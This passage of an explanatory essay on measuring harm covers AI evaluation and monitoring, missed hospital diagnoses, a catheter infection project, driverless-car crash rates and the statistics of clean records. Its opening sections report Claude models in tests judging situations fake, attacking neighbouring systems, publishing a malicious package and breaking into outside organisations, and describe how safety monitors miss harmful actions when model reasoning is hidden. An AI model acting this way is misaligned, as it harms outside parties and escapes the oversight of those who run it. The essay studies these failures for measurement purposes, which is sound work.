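The result also depends on where the rerun starts. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic put the reminder about scope immediately before the harmful action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps before it. The internal model was offered its way out when it was already debating whether the internet was real, and took it within ten steps in only 40% of reruns. By then each model had a history of its own actions and tended to continue them. So the effect of the operator's note to Opus 4.7 doesn't show that the same sentence would have worked as well in the original instructions, some 1,800 actions earlier.

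Comparisons between models are less reliable still, because the later model has to continue from another model's actions. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every rerun that started after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never declined when the rerun started after the internal model had begun attacking its neighbours. Anthropic therefore also built full simulations that start from the beginning. In 150 runs per model, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all the harmful runs, the models had correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

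### When AI grades the transcripts

Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all of their verdicts by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will usually be too strict in the other. So the drop from 69% to 23% for Opus 4.7 is more trustworthy than either number alone.

Anthropic offers fairly little evidence that people and AI graders agree. In one set of tests, a model scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, and Anthropic reports that the scores seemed well calibrated when people reviewed individual transcripts. It would be more informative to have people and the model grade the same transcripts separately and report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Raw agreement would be high even by chance, because serious misbehaviour is rare. If a person and a model each flagged a random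 2% of transcripts, they would agree on about 96% of them.

AI reviewers can disagree with each other. Anthropic ran two of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. One, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool, would have stopped 66% of the model's actions. The other, which looks for sabotage and recklessness after the fact, flagged about 1%. The monitors have different instructions, so comparing them isn't a pure test of reliability, but a count of dangerous actions would depend almost entirely on which monitor was used.

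The second monitor could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the internet as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Hiding part of a transcript from a reviewer is easy, and here it made a very large difference. But the same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written in its reasoning that it was causing harm. The monitor would probably have missed the attack if it had seen only the commands.

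## Missed diagnoses in 29 hospitals: harm from what was not done

A wrong drug or an infected wound usually leaves a trace in the patient's record, but a missed diagnosis often doesn't, because the error is a failure to act. In January 2024, Andrew Auerbach, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues published a study of such errors at 29 American academic hospitals. *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes it as the largest study of diagnostic error in which doctors had read every record.

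The most widely used definition of a diagnostic error, from the National Academy of Medicine (formerly the Institute of Medicine), is a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A correct diagnosis therefore counts as an error if it comes too late.

### Reading the records of patients who got worse

The researchers chose a group of patients in which harmful errors were likely. They started with more than 24,000 adults who, in 2019, had died in hospital or moved to intensive care after their second day there. They excluded patients who had gone straight from the emergency department to intensive care, to avoid counting mistakes made on arrival. *Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* (Ahmed and Niven, 2024) lists other exclusions, such as patients receiving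 only comfort care. The researchers then randomly selected up to 100 of the remaining records from each hospital, 2,428 in all. Of these patients, 1,863 had died.

Two doctors trained to judge errors read each patient's whole electronic record, using structured forms. If they disagreed at all about whether there had been a diagnostic error, a third doctor decided. The reviewers then judged whether each error had harmed the patient.

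They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 550 patients, or 23% (95% confidence interval 20.9% to 25.3%). The error harmed 436 of them, about 18% of everyone in the study, and contributed to 121 deaths, about one in 15 of all deaths in the study. Most of the errors were delays, for instance because staff called a specialist too late or took too long to consider another diagnosis. About half of the errors were in patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

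The high rate of one patient in four or five applies only to patients who had become much sicker or died. The senior author, Jeffrey Schnipper, said in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study doesn't give the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in hospitals. Reviewers are also especially prone to hindsight bias when they judge delays. A slight fever on the second day looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that the patient had sepsis on the fourth.

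Two studies of broader groups found lower rates. In *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (2025), Anuj Dalal and colleagues reviewed 675 of 9,147 general medical cases at a Boston hospital. They took extra records from high-risk patients but also included some whose stay had been uneventful, and weighted the results to represent all the cases. They estimated that 7.2% of patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% a severely harmful one. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%.

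### Why earlier counts found so few

The Harvard reviewers classed 8% of the injuries in New York as failures of diagnosis. Auerbach and colleagues point out in Healio's *Harmful diagnostic errors common among hospitalized patients* (2024) that a much more recent study of hospital injuries found diagnostic errors in only 10 of nearly 1,000. That study had not screened specifically for problems with diagnosis.

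Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with back pain and a mild fever. The doctor diagnoses a strained muscle, prescribes a painkiller and sends him home, but the man has an abscess pressing on his spinal cord. Ten days later he can't move his legs, and an ambulance takes him to a different hospital, which finds the abscess.

The first hospital's record describes ordinary back pain and a treatment that fits that diagnosis, with no mention of an abscess. None of the usual screening criteria would flag it, because nobody operated, gave an antidote or recorded an unexpected death. The second hospital's record contains the right diagnosis and the injury, but perhaps only a line about the earlier visit. A reviewer would need both records to see the error.

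*Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) describes a study that measured how much charts miss by sending actors with rehearsed symptoms to general medical clinics. The researchers knew the right care for those symptoms, so they could work out how much the doctors spent on inappropriate tests and treatments. The charts revealed only 5% of that spending.

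Newman-Toker also compares two studies of emergency departments at the same two hospitals. One followed patients forward, including by telephone, and the other reviewed charts selected by triggers. The first found 18 times as many diagnostic injuries and 27 times as many deaths from misdiagnosis. The same research group did both studies, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere. But even a much smaller ratio would mean that chart reviews miss most diagnostic injuries.

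### What autopsies add

An autopsy can supply a diagnosis that the medical record lacks, because pathologists compare what they find with what the doctors were treating. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* cites an estimate that 10% to 20% of autopsies reveal an error that could have changed the treatment, though not all of those patients would have lived. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) uses autopsy studies to estimate that misdiagnosis accounts for 8.4% of hospital deaths (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 13.1%).

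They convert this into about 82,000 deaths a year in American hospitals, which implies nearly a million hospital deaths in total. If hospital deaths are closer to 700,000 a year, the same share would be about 59,000.

But hospitals do few autopsies. *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* cites a recommendation that teaching hospitals autopsy at least 25% of patients who die, but says few do and rates are often around 10% or lower. If doctors mostly ask for an autopsy when a death puzzles them, missed diagnoses will be more common among autopsied patients than among other patients who died. An autopsy also can't show whether a doctor could have found the disease with the evidence available at the time, and autopsies don't cover patients who survived with a disability.

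### The estimate of 795,000

Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled after a missed or delayed diagnosis in any care setting, including clinics and emergency departments. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of the 795,000 die.

They started from diseases instead of patient records. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied three numbers:

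serious harms = new cases × share missed or delayed × share of those errors that led to serious harm

The United States, for example, had about 952,000 strokes a year, and published studies suggested that doctors initially missed 17.5% of them, or about 166,000. The researchers assumed that about 56% of those errors ended in death or permanent disability, which gives 94,000 serious harms. The share of cases that doctors miss ranges from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses.

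The 15 diseases account for only about half of the total. The rest depends on assumptions about diseases that the researchers did not study individually.

| Part of the estimate | Serious harms a year | How the researchers got it |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 diseases | 403,000 | Error rates for each disease |
| Other vascular events, infections and cancers | 200,000 | Average error rates from the 15 diseases |
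| All other diseases | 192,000 | Assumed that the three groups above cause 75.8% of serious harm |

The weakest input is the share of errors that lead to serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, traced it to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors, or 30.8%. Newman-Toker and colleagues adjusted this average up or down according to how dangerous each disease was. Two of the studies relied on errors that doctors recalled, and doctors are more likely to remember an error that ended badly. Two others used triggers to select records, which also favours harmful cases. The fifth relied on voluntary reports and probably missed serious harm.

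Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also objected that the estimate includes strokes and infections that hospitals listed as secondary diagnoses, and applies the same harm rate to them. If a missed disease had killed or disabled the patient, the hospital would probably have listed it first. Counting only first-listed diagnoses reduces the total to 549,000, which they thought was closer to the truth.

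The autopsy evidence also favours the lower estimate, which attributes 9.8% of all American deaths to misdiagnosis. That is within the range from hospital autopsies, while the main estimate of 14.1% is above it. The estimates aren't strictly comparable with the autopsy range, since many people die outside hospitals.

Neither total shows how many people a prompt diagnosis would have saved. The method counts patients who suffered serious harm from a disease that doctors had missed, but some strokes kill or disable people whatever the doctors do. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the harm was preventable. Like the older estimates of deaths from medical error, the calculation has no control group.

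Some of the error rates came from an already disputed 2022 review of emergency departments by the same lead author. *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023), in the emergency doctors' magazine ACEP Now, reports that the review's rate of fatal errors rested on one small study with a single death. The statistical uncertainty ran from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year, but the summary gave a much narrower range that the reviewers had chosen themselves. Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic errors, accused them of "cherry picking". This criticism applies mainly to the review's national totals. The later estimate used the review's rates for five diseases, including stroke and sepsis, and those rates had more evidence behind them.

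Hundreds of thousands of Americans a year probably suffer serious harm after a missed diagnosis. But the differences between diseases are more useful than the total. Newman-Toker attributes the low rate of missed heart attacks to better tests, standard procedures for chest pain and financial incentives for hospitals, which suggests that much of the harm from other diseases is preventable too.

### Looking for patients who come back

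A missed diagnosis can come to light when the patient returns to hospital and another clinician makes it. In *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, Raffel, Kantor and colleagues (2020) reviewed 391 cases of patients who had returned to one hospital within seven days of going home, and found a diagnostic error during the first stay in 5.6% of them. Reviewers can use the return visit to decide which earlier record to read and often what to look for. But this method misses patients who return to a different hospital and those who die at home.

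Researchers can also search insurance or hospital data for a suspicious sequence, such as an emergency visit soon followed by a stroke. Some people would have visited anyway, with a broken wrist, for instance, so researchers need to subtract those visits. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* did this for 122,289 stroke admissions. In 9.7% of them, the patient had been to an emergency department shortly before. The normal rate of visits was 4.0%, which left 5.7% as possible missed strokes.

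Counting suspicious earlier visits doesn't show which ones involved an error, but it needs no reviewer's opinion and so avoids hindsight bias. It also allows a comparison with patients who had no such visit. Across the emergency conditions in the study, 15.6% of patients with a suspicious earlier visit died within 30 days, compared with 14.8% of the others. The difference is small, given that the 795,000 estimate implies about one death for every seven missed diagnoses. The study probably understates the harm, because it couldn't include patients who died before reaching hospital, and because those whom doctors sent home may have been less ill to begin with. Still, it suggests that many patients who die after a missed diagnosis would have died anyway.

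Newman-Toker recommends this kind of comparison, along with measuring the time from first symptom to diagnosis and asking patients later whether the diagnosis was right. He would judge preventability by whether deaths from misdiagnosis fall after a hospital changes something.

### What AI advice leaves out

Researchers who test AI systems can avoid some of these difficulties by deciding in advance what a good answer should contain. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a particular blood test, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. An AI system made a severe omission if it failed to recommend an action that all three had rated 9, and a severe error of commission if it recommended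 one that all three had rated 1.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

They also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything. It risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. A test that counted only dangerous recommendations would have given this adviser a perfect score.

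The rates don't measure how often AI advice injures real patients. The automated grader often marked an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The researchers also compiled the list of actions from the suggestions of eight language models, so the test might not penalise a model for omitting something that all eight had overlooked.

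Giving the AI's advice to a doctor didn't prevent omissions. In a randomised study of 101 doctors, those with access to AI wrote better plans than those without, but they often left out the AI's good recommendations. A doctor reading a plausible plan also can't easily notice what is missing from it.

A model's omissions can be concentrated in particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. On one question about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several other questions, so an average over all subjects would hide its high score on this one.

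AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the record, can also leave things out. Raj Ratwani leads a safety research centre at the American hospital group MedStar Health. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he says the centre's evaluations found that the tools made multiple errors in every consultation, and that some drafts omitted critical information the doctor and patient had discussed. He gave no breakdown by type or severity, so it's unclear how often the omissions mattered.

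Doctors are supposed to correct the drafts, but they may not notice the errors. In simulations of a related task, 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. An omission from the notes could also mislead later reviewers. If a patient mentions chest pain and the tool leaves it out, a reviewer may conclude that the doctor had no reason to suspect a heart attack. Comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the consultations would reveal such omissions.

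### A code review that misses a flaw

Suppose a company asks an agent to review a change to its online shop. The new code lets customers download an invoice by entering its number. It checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. The agent reads the code, runs the tests, suggests a clearer variable name and approves the change. Two months later, a customer mistypes an invoice number and sees another customer's name and address.

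Every action in the agent's transcript was allowed. The agent deleted nothing, stayed within the company's systems and used no stolen password. A search for forbidden actions would therefore find nothing, even if repeated. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning might also miss the problem, because the agent never thought about who owned the invoice.

The company could detect such omissions by planting known flaws in some changes and counting how many the agent reports, much as Wu and colleagues checked advice against a list. It should also include changes without flaws, since an agent could find every flaw by objecting to everything. Newman-Toker and colleagues similarly say that catching more disease by raising more false alarms isn't an improvement in diagnosis. The main weakness of this test is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

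The company could also ask a second reviewer to check the same changes without seeing the first review. Suppose 10,000 changes contain 200 serious flaws, though nobody knows this, and each reviewer finds 160. If their mistakes are independent, they will find 128 of the same flaws. The company can then estimate the total:

estimated flaws = found by first × found by second ÷ found by both = 160 × 160 ÷ 128 = 200

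Together the reviewers have found 192 flaws, so the company can estimate that about 8 remain. But two copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. If both had found the same 150 flaws, they would have found only 170 between them, and the formula would give a total of 171. The company would think that one flaw remained when there were 30. Using models from different developers should help. In the medical test, models did better when reviewing another model's work than their own, although the average gain was only 2.6 percentage points.

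Finally, the company could look for approved changes that programmers had to repair or reverse within a few months, and read the original reviews, as Raffel and colleagues did with returning patients. This would find real flaws that nobody had thought to plant, but only after they had caused trouble or someone had noticed them. The company would also need to have kept the transcript of the original review, and in the invoice example that review was two months old.

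## The Michigan catheter project: choosing what to divide by

A company that has counted the flaws its agent missed still has to choose what to divide the count by, such as the number of reviews or lines of code. Hospitals have had to make the same choice for decades. A well-known case concerns central lines, the tubes that doctors pass into a large vein near the heart to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can get into the blood along the line. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) estimates that these infections cause up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

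### Five practices that everyone already knew

In 2003 hospitals in Michigan launched a joint safety project, usually known as Keystone. To prevent these infections, the hospitals wanted staff to do five things: wash their hands, use full sterile clothing and drapes, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and take out lines that patients no longer needed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five, and the hard part was getting busy staff to do them every time.

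Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, and they joined a conference call every other week. Staff kept the supplies on a single cart and used a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, a colleague could stop the procedure, except in an emergency. The team discussed daily which lines could come out and saw its own infection figures monthly. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives about chlorhexidine. At the start, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 56 had it in stock.

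Infection-control staff counted the infections and divided them by catheter-days. A catheter-day is one day that one patient has a central line, and a patient with three lines still adds only one catheter-day per day. The 103 units that reported data recorded 375,757 catheter-days.

| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Before | 16 to 18 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.7 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.7 | 1.4 |

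The median fell to zero within three months and stayed there, so at least half the units reported no infections in a typical quarter. The mean fell by 82%, but the estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that adjusted for hospital size and type.

The mean of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days probably overstates the starting rate. The units had been reporting a total of 695 infections a year. At the study's average of about 190 catheter-days per unit per month, they would have had about 234,000 catheter-days a year, which works out to about 3 infections per 1,000. The mean was probably higher because it gave every unit equal weight. A small unit with one infection in 50 catheter-days has a rate of 20 per 1,000, and a few such units raise the mean a lot.

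The project also had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to start and to choose its own date. Forty-eight of the 103 units contributed no data from before the project, mostly because they had begun the new practices immediately. Among the 53 that reported continuously from the beginning, the reduction was larger, at 85%, so the missing data probably didn't create the improvement.

### Two units that swap places

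Here are two invented hospital units. One cares for patients for a couple of days after heart surgery, and the other treats patients who are ill for much longer.

| | Surgical unit | Medical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a central line | 500 | 200 |
| Average days with a line | 2 | 10 |
| Catheter-days | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Infections | 3 | 4 |
| **Infections per 1,000 patients** | 6 | 20 |
| **Infections per 1,000 catheter-days** | 3 | 2 |

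A patient in the medical unit is more than three times as likely to get an infection, but a line there is less likely to become infected on any given day. A patient would care about the first rate, but the second is a better guide to how well staff look after the lines, since staff can't control how long patients need them, which in the medical unit is ten days.

Even the second rate could be unfair. If most infections come from insertion, the fairest denominator would be the number of insertions, which is 500 in the surgical unit and perhaps 200 in the medical unit. The Michigan project could not check this because it kept the work simple by not recording how long each patient had a line.

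Dividing by catheter-days also doesn't capture the benefit of one of the five practices, removing unnecessary catheters. Removing them prevents infections, but it also reduces the number of catheter-days. If a unit removes mostly low-risk catheters, its rate may even go up. This doesn't seem to have mattered much in Michigan, where the number of catheter-days hardly changed, but a hospital that wanted to know whether it was injuring fewer people would also need to look at the total number of infections.

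### The English repeat

England ran its own version, *Matching Michigan*, in more than 200 intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. It succeeded by one standard, as the infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, close to Michigan's final 1.4.

But the English units joined in four groups at different times, so the later groups showed what was happening without the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had picked up before intensive care, which the programme didn't target, were falling just as fast. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted a decline that was already under way as an effect of the programme.

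Some of the waiting units may have adopted the recommended practices early, since anyone could read about them on a public website. The programme may therefore have done more than the comparison with those units suggests. For Michigan, Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial elsewhere, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. Some of Michigan's improvement was therefore probably real, but nobody can say how much.

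The researchers also spent about 910 hours watching staff, mainly in 17 of the participating units. One unit had transformed its practice because of the programme, five said it had helped them improve, and eleven had changed little. Since 2007, the government had been pressing English hospitals to adopt nearly the same practices, and most staff were already following them. Only two of the 17 units consistently used the checklist while inserting a line.

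Dixon-Woods and colleagues take England's low starting rate, less than half of Michigan's 7.7, as a sign of this earlier progress. That comparison may not be sound. England's overall figure of 2.01 was all infections divided by all catheter-days. If its starting rate was calculated the same way, the comparable Michigan rate is about 3, and England started no lower.

### The same infection, counted differently

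The English units all received the same definitions, yet they counted differently. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) found little sign of cheating and found that most of the variation had ordinary causes.

The programme accepted two definitions of an infection. The stricter one required a laboratory to find the same microbe in blood from the line and in blood from elsewhere in the body. The looser one required only a single positive sample and a doctor's judgement that the line was to blame. Many laboratories couldn't support the stricter test, so about two-thirds of the reported infections met only the looser definition. Intensive care doctors usually made that judgement themselves, whereas Michigan had asked infection-control staff from outside the unit to report the figures.

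Units also differed in which patients they left out. Some excluded people who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was so low. Others excluded unusual cases, such as patients with several lines after complicated operations. These choices can change a unit's rate even when its care is identical. Suppose a unit has 10 infections in 4,000 catheter-days, a rate of 2.5 per 1,000. If it drops 1,000 low-risk days without any infections, its rate becomes 3.3. If it instead drops a few complicated patients, who account for 200 days and 3 infections, its rate becomes 1.8.

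The largest differences may have arisen before anyone applied a definition. In 17 units that agreed to outside checks, doctors took between about 5 and 40 blood cultures per 100 patient-days, and a unit that takes few cultures will find few infections, an example of surveillance bias. Once a culture was positive, the outside reviewers agreed with the unit's classification 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which is high for medical chart review. Checking only how staff classified positive cultures would therefore have missed much of the problem.

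The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) concluded that policymakers should be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the standard national system England set up for counting these infections.

### Anaesthetics and drugs

For anaesthesia, the natural denominator is the number of anaesthetics. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* gives the American death rate as 1 per 1,000 anaesthetics in 1940 and about 1 per 15,000 in recent estimates. A count of deaths alone could hide that progress. If doctors now gave fifteen times as many anaesthetics as in 1940, about as many patients would die from anaesthesia each year, though each patient's risk would be far smaller.

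The rate also depends on which deaths are in the numerator. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* pooled studies from before and after 1990. Between the two periods, deaths from all causes around the time of surgery rose from 19 to 25 per 10,000 anaesthetics, while deaths that reviewers blamed on the anaesthetic fell from 1.75 to 0.67. Both changes could be due to chance. Still, judging anaesthetists by all deaths would mostly measure how sick their patients were.

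The right denominator for drug injuries depends on the decision. *Preventable adverse drug events in hospitalized patients* found nearly twice as many injuries per patient-day in intensive care as in other wards, but no difference after adjusting for the number of drugs. A hospital with one pharmacist to spare should divide by patient-days and send the pharmacist to intensive care, where there are more injuries to prevent. It should divide by the number of drugs if it wants to know whether intensive care staff handle drugs less safely.

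### Crashes per million miles

Driverless cars have the best exposure data of any AI system, because companies record every mile. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. In the company's latest analysis, its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to roughly 185 such crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, against a human benchmark of about 3.8.

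Waymo has an interest in the answer, but an outside study found a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, looked at about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

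The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Driverless car companies report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention. For *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS researchers therefore read the description of each crash and kept only those for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the crashes. If Waymo's 64 qualifying driverless crashes were also 22% of its total, its cars had about 290 crashes of every kind, or 5.8 per million miles. That is above the human rate of 4.06, so using the total would make the cars look more dangerous than human drivers.

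The researchers' rule probably biases the comparison slightly against Waymo, if anything, because they counted every Waymo crash that should have been reported but only the human crashes that actually were.

Roads matter as much as crash types. Waymo's figures to December 2025 show serious-injury crashes per million miles in each city.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.01 | 0.10 |
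| Los Angeles | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| San Francisco | 0.04 | 0.43 |

Human drivers in San Francisco have more than four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, and Waymo's cars have a similar gap. If Waymo moved half its Phoenix cars to San Francisco, its overall crash rate would rise even though the cars were the same. Comparing drivers within each city removes this problem, but it doesn't account for differences in where they drive within the city. A taxi may spend its day at busy junctions, while a commuter covers most of the distance on a motorway.

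IIHS's own results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about reporting crashes to the police may explain some of the variation. IIHS complains in Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) that patchy American data make such comparisons difficult. Considerable error in the benchmark would not erase a reduction as large as 68%, but it might change the ranking of the cities.

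### When nobody knows the exposure

Most AI systems have no public record of use like the mileage of driverless cars. Public health officials often lack such a figure for infections too, so they use a stand-in. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try this with two kinds of AI incident, using cases from a public database built largely on news reports.

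They began with driverless cars, where they could check the method against collisions that companies must report to the state of California. The monthly counts from news reports matched the official ones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each series to sort 85 months into phases, such as "rapid expansion", the two series agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.06).

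From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of reported incidents was roughly flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the count stayed up because of more driving, not more dangerous driving. They may well be right, but their evidence is weak. A trend that strong would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274). The incidents also seem to include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, and the denominator leaves out the miles driven by both groups.

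Choosing a denominator is harder for deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI, because nobody knows how many are made. The researchers used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star's weight halving every two years. Reported incidents surged in 2023, but after the researchers adjusted for stars and media attention, the rise began in March 2022. Shorter half-lives gave the same pattern. However, stars measure programmers' interest in the tools rather than how much they are used, and one person with one copy of a tool can make thousands of fakes.

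### Five denominators for agents

Developers of AI agents have logs, so they don't need to rely on bookmarks. Their problem is choosing among several easily defended measures of exposure. Suppose a company replaces an agent that did short jobs with one that does long ones, and compares a month of each.

| | Old agent | New agent | Change in the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 10 | 20 | |
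| Runs | 100,000 | 20,000 | 10 times higher |
| Actions | 1 million | 4 million | Half |
| Hours a person would have needed | 10,000 | 80,000 | A quarter |
| Irreversible actions | 20,000 | 40,000 | The same |
| Users | 5,000 | 5,000 | Twice as high |

The company could truthfully announce that its agent had become ten times more dangerous or four times safer.

Runs are the easiest to count and the least comparable. Actions are also hard to compare, though they look more precise, because a single action can delete one file or run a script that deletes a thousand. An agent that reads many files before it changes anything will have a lower accident rate per action, which may reflect real caution or just extra reads that raise the action count.

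Dividing by the hours an agent works would be a bad choice. If faster chips doubled an agent's speed, its rate of harm per hour would double with no change in behaviour. Dividing by the time a skilled person would need for the same job avoids this, and is useful to a manager deciding whether to give the job to a person or an agent. But someone has to estimate that time, and the company selling the agent will be tempted to estimate high.

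The number of irreversible actions, such as sending an email or wiping a disk, comes closest to measuring the chances for serious harm. Dividing by it has the same drawback as dividing by catheter-days, because an agent that finds a way to do the job without deleting anything gets no credit. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances. PocketOS's founder would have called the deletion of the company's database irreversible until Railway recovered the data. This denominator also doesn't work for omissions like the missed invoice flaw, for which the obvious choice is the number of changes the agent reviewed.

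A rate per user shows how much risk a typical customer takes on. It works badly when one customer runs thousands of agents, and worse when the victims are not customers, like the outside organisations that Claude models broke into during tests.

For accidents such as deleted databases, the best single denominator is probably the number of irreversible actions, provided that the developer also publishes its list of what counts as irreversible and the number of accidents. A customer deciding whether to use the agent would also want the rate per hour of human work. Whatever the unit, the denominator should include only activity in which the harm could have happened, which would exclude many of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts.

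### How much a clean record proves

Developers would most like to report no accidents at all. How much that is worth depends on the exposure behind it. If each run has a probability p of causing harm, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

95% upper limit on the risk ≈ 3 ÷ n

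Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| To show that the risk is below | Runs needed without a single event |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

One event raises the requirement by more than half, because the upper limit is then about 4.7 ÷ n.

*Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports that a teaching hospital had no deaths from anaesthesia in eight years. Most other recent studies found fewer than 1 death per 10,000 anaesthetics, and the hospital would need about 30,000 anaesthetics without a death to show that its rate was also that low. In Austin, where human drivers have 0.18 serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would have to drive about 17 million miles without one to show that their rate was lower.

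The rule assumes that whoever is counting would notice every event. If a search catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future use. Repeating one easy task 3,000 times shows little about a different task, and a new version of the model needs a new record.

In March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents and had not detected any sabotage or scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). If that traffic covered 10,000 sessions, and the monitors would have caught every case, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. With 10 million sessions, the limit would be 3 in 10 million. The high coverage is reassuring in either case, but calculating the limit requires the number of sessions. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, so it wasn't a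 random sample, and the count would miss any unusual risks in those setups.

Longer tasks can make a good safety record out of date. Suppose a developer completes 300,000 runs of 10 actions each without an accident. It can claim a risk below 1 in 100,000 per run, or 1 in a million per action. Then customers start giving the same agent jobs that take 2,000 actions. If the risk per action stays the same, the evidence now supports a limit of only about 1 in 500 per run, which is 200 times higher than the limit the developer published.

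The risk per action may change during a run. An agent on a long job can reach situations that short tests don't include, and after a bad decision it may take hundreds more harmful steps, as Claude Mythos 5 did after deciding to publish its malicious package. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions. When OpenAI tried such a model internally, it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had not caught, and paused access. A developer could check whether the risk changes by reporting separate rates for, say, the first 100 actions of a run and those after the thousandth, but only if its tests include enough runs that long.

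## Mid Staffordshire and the hospital mortality ratio

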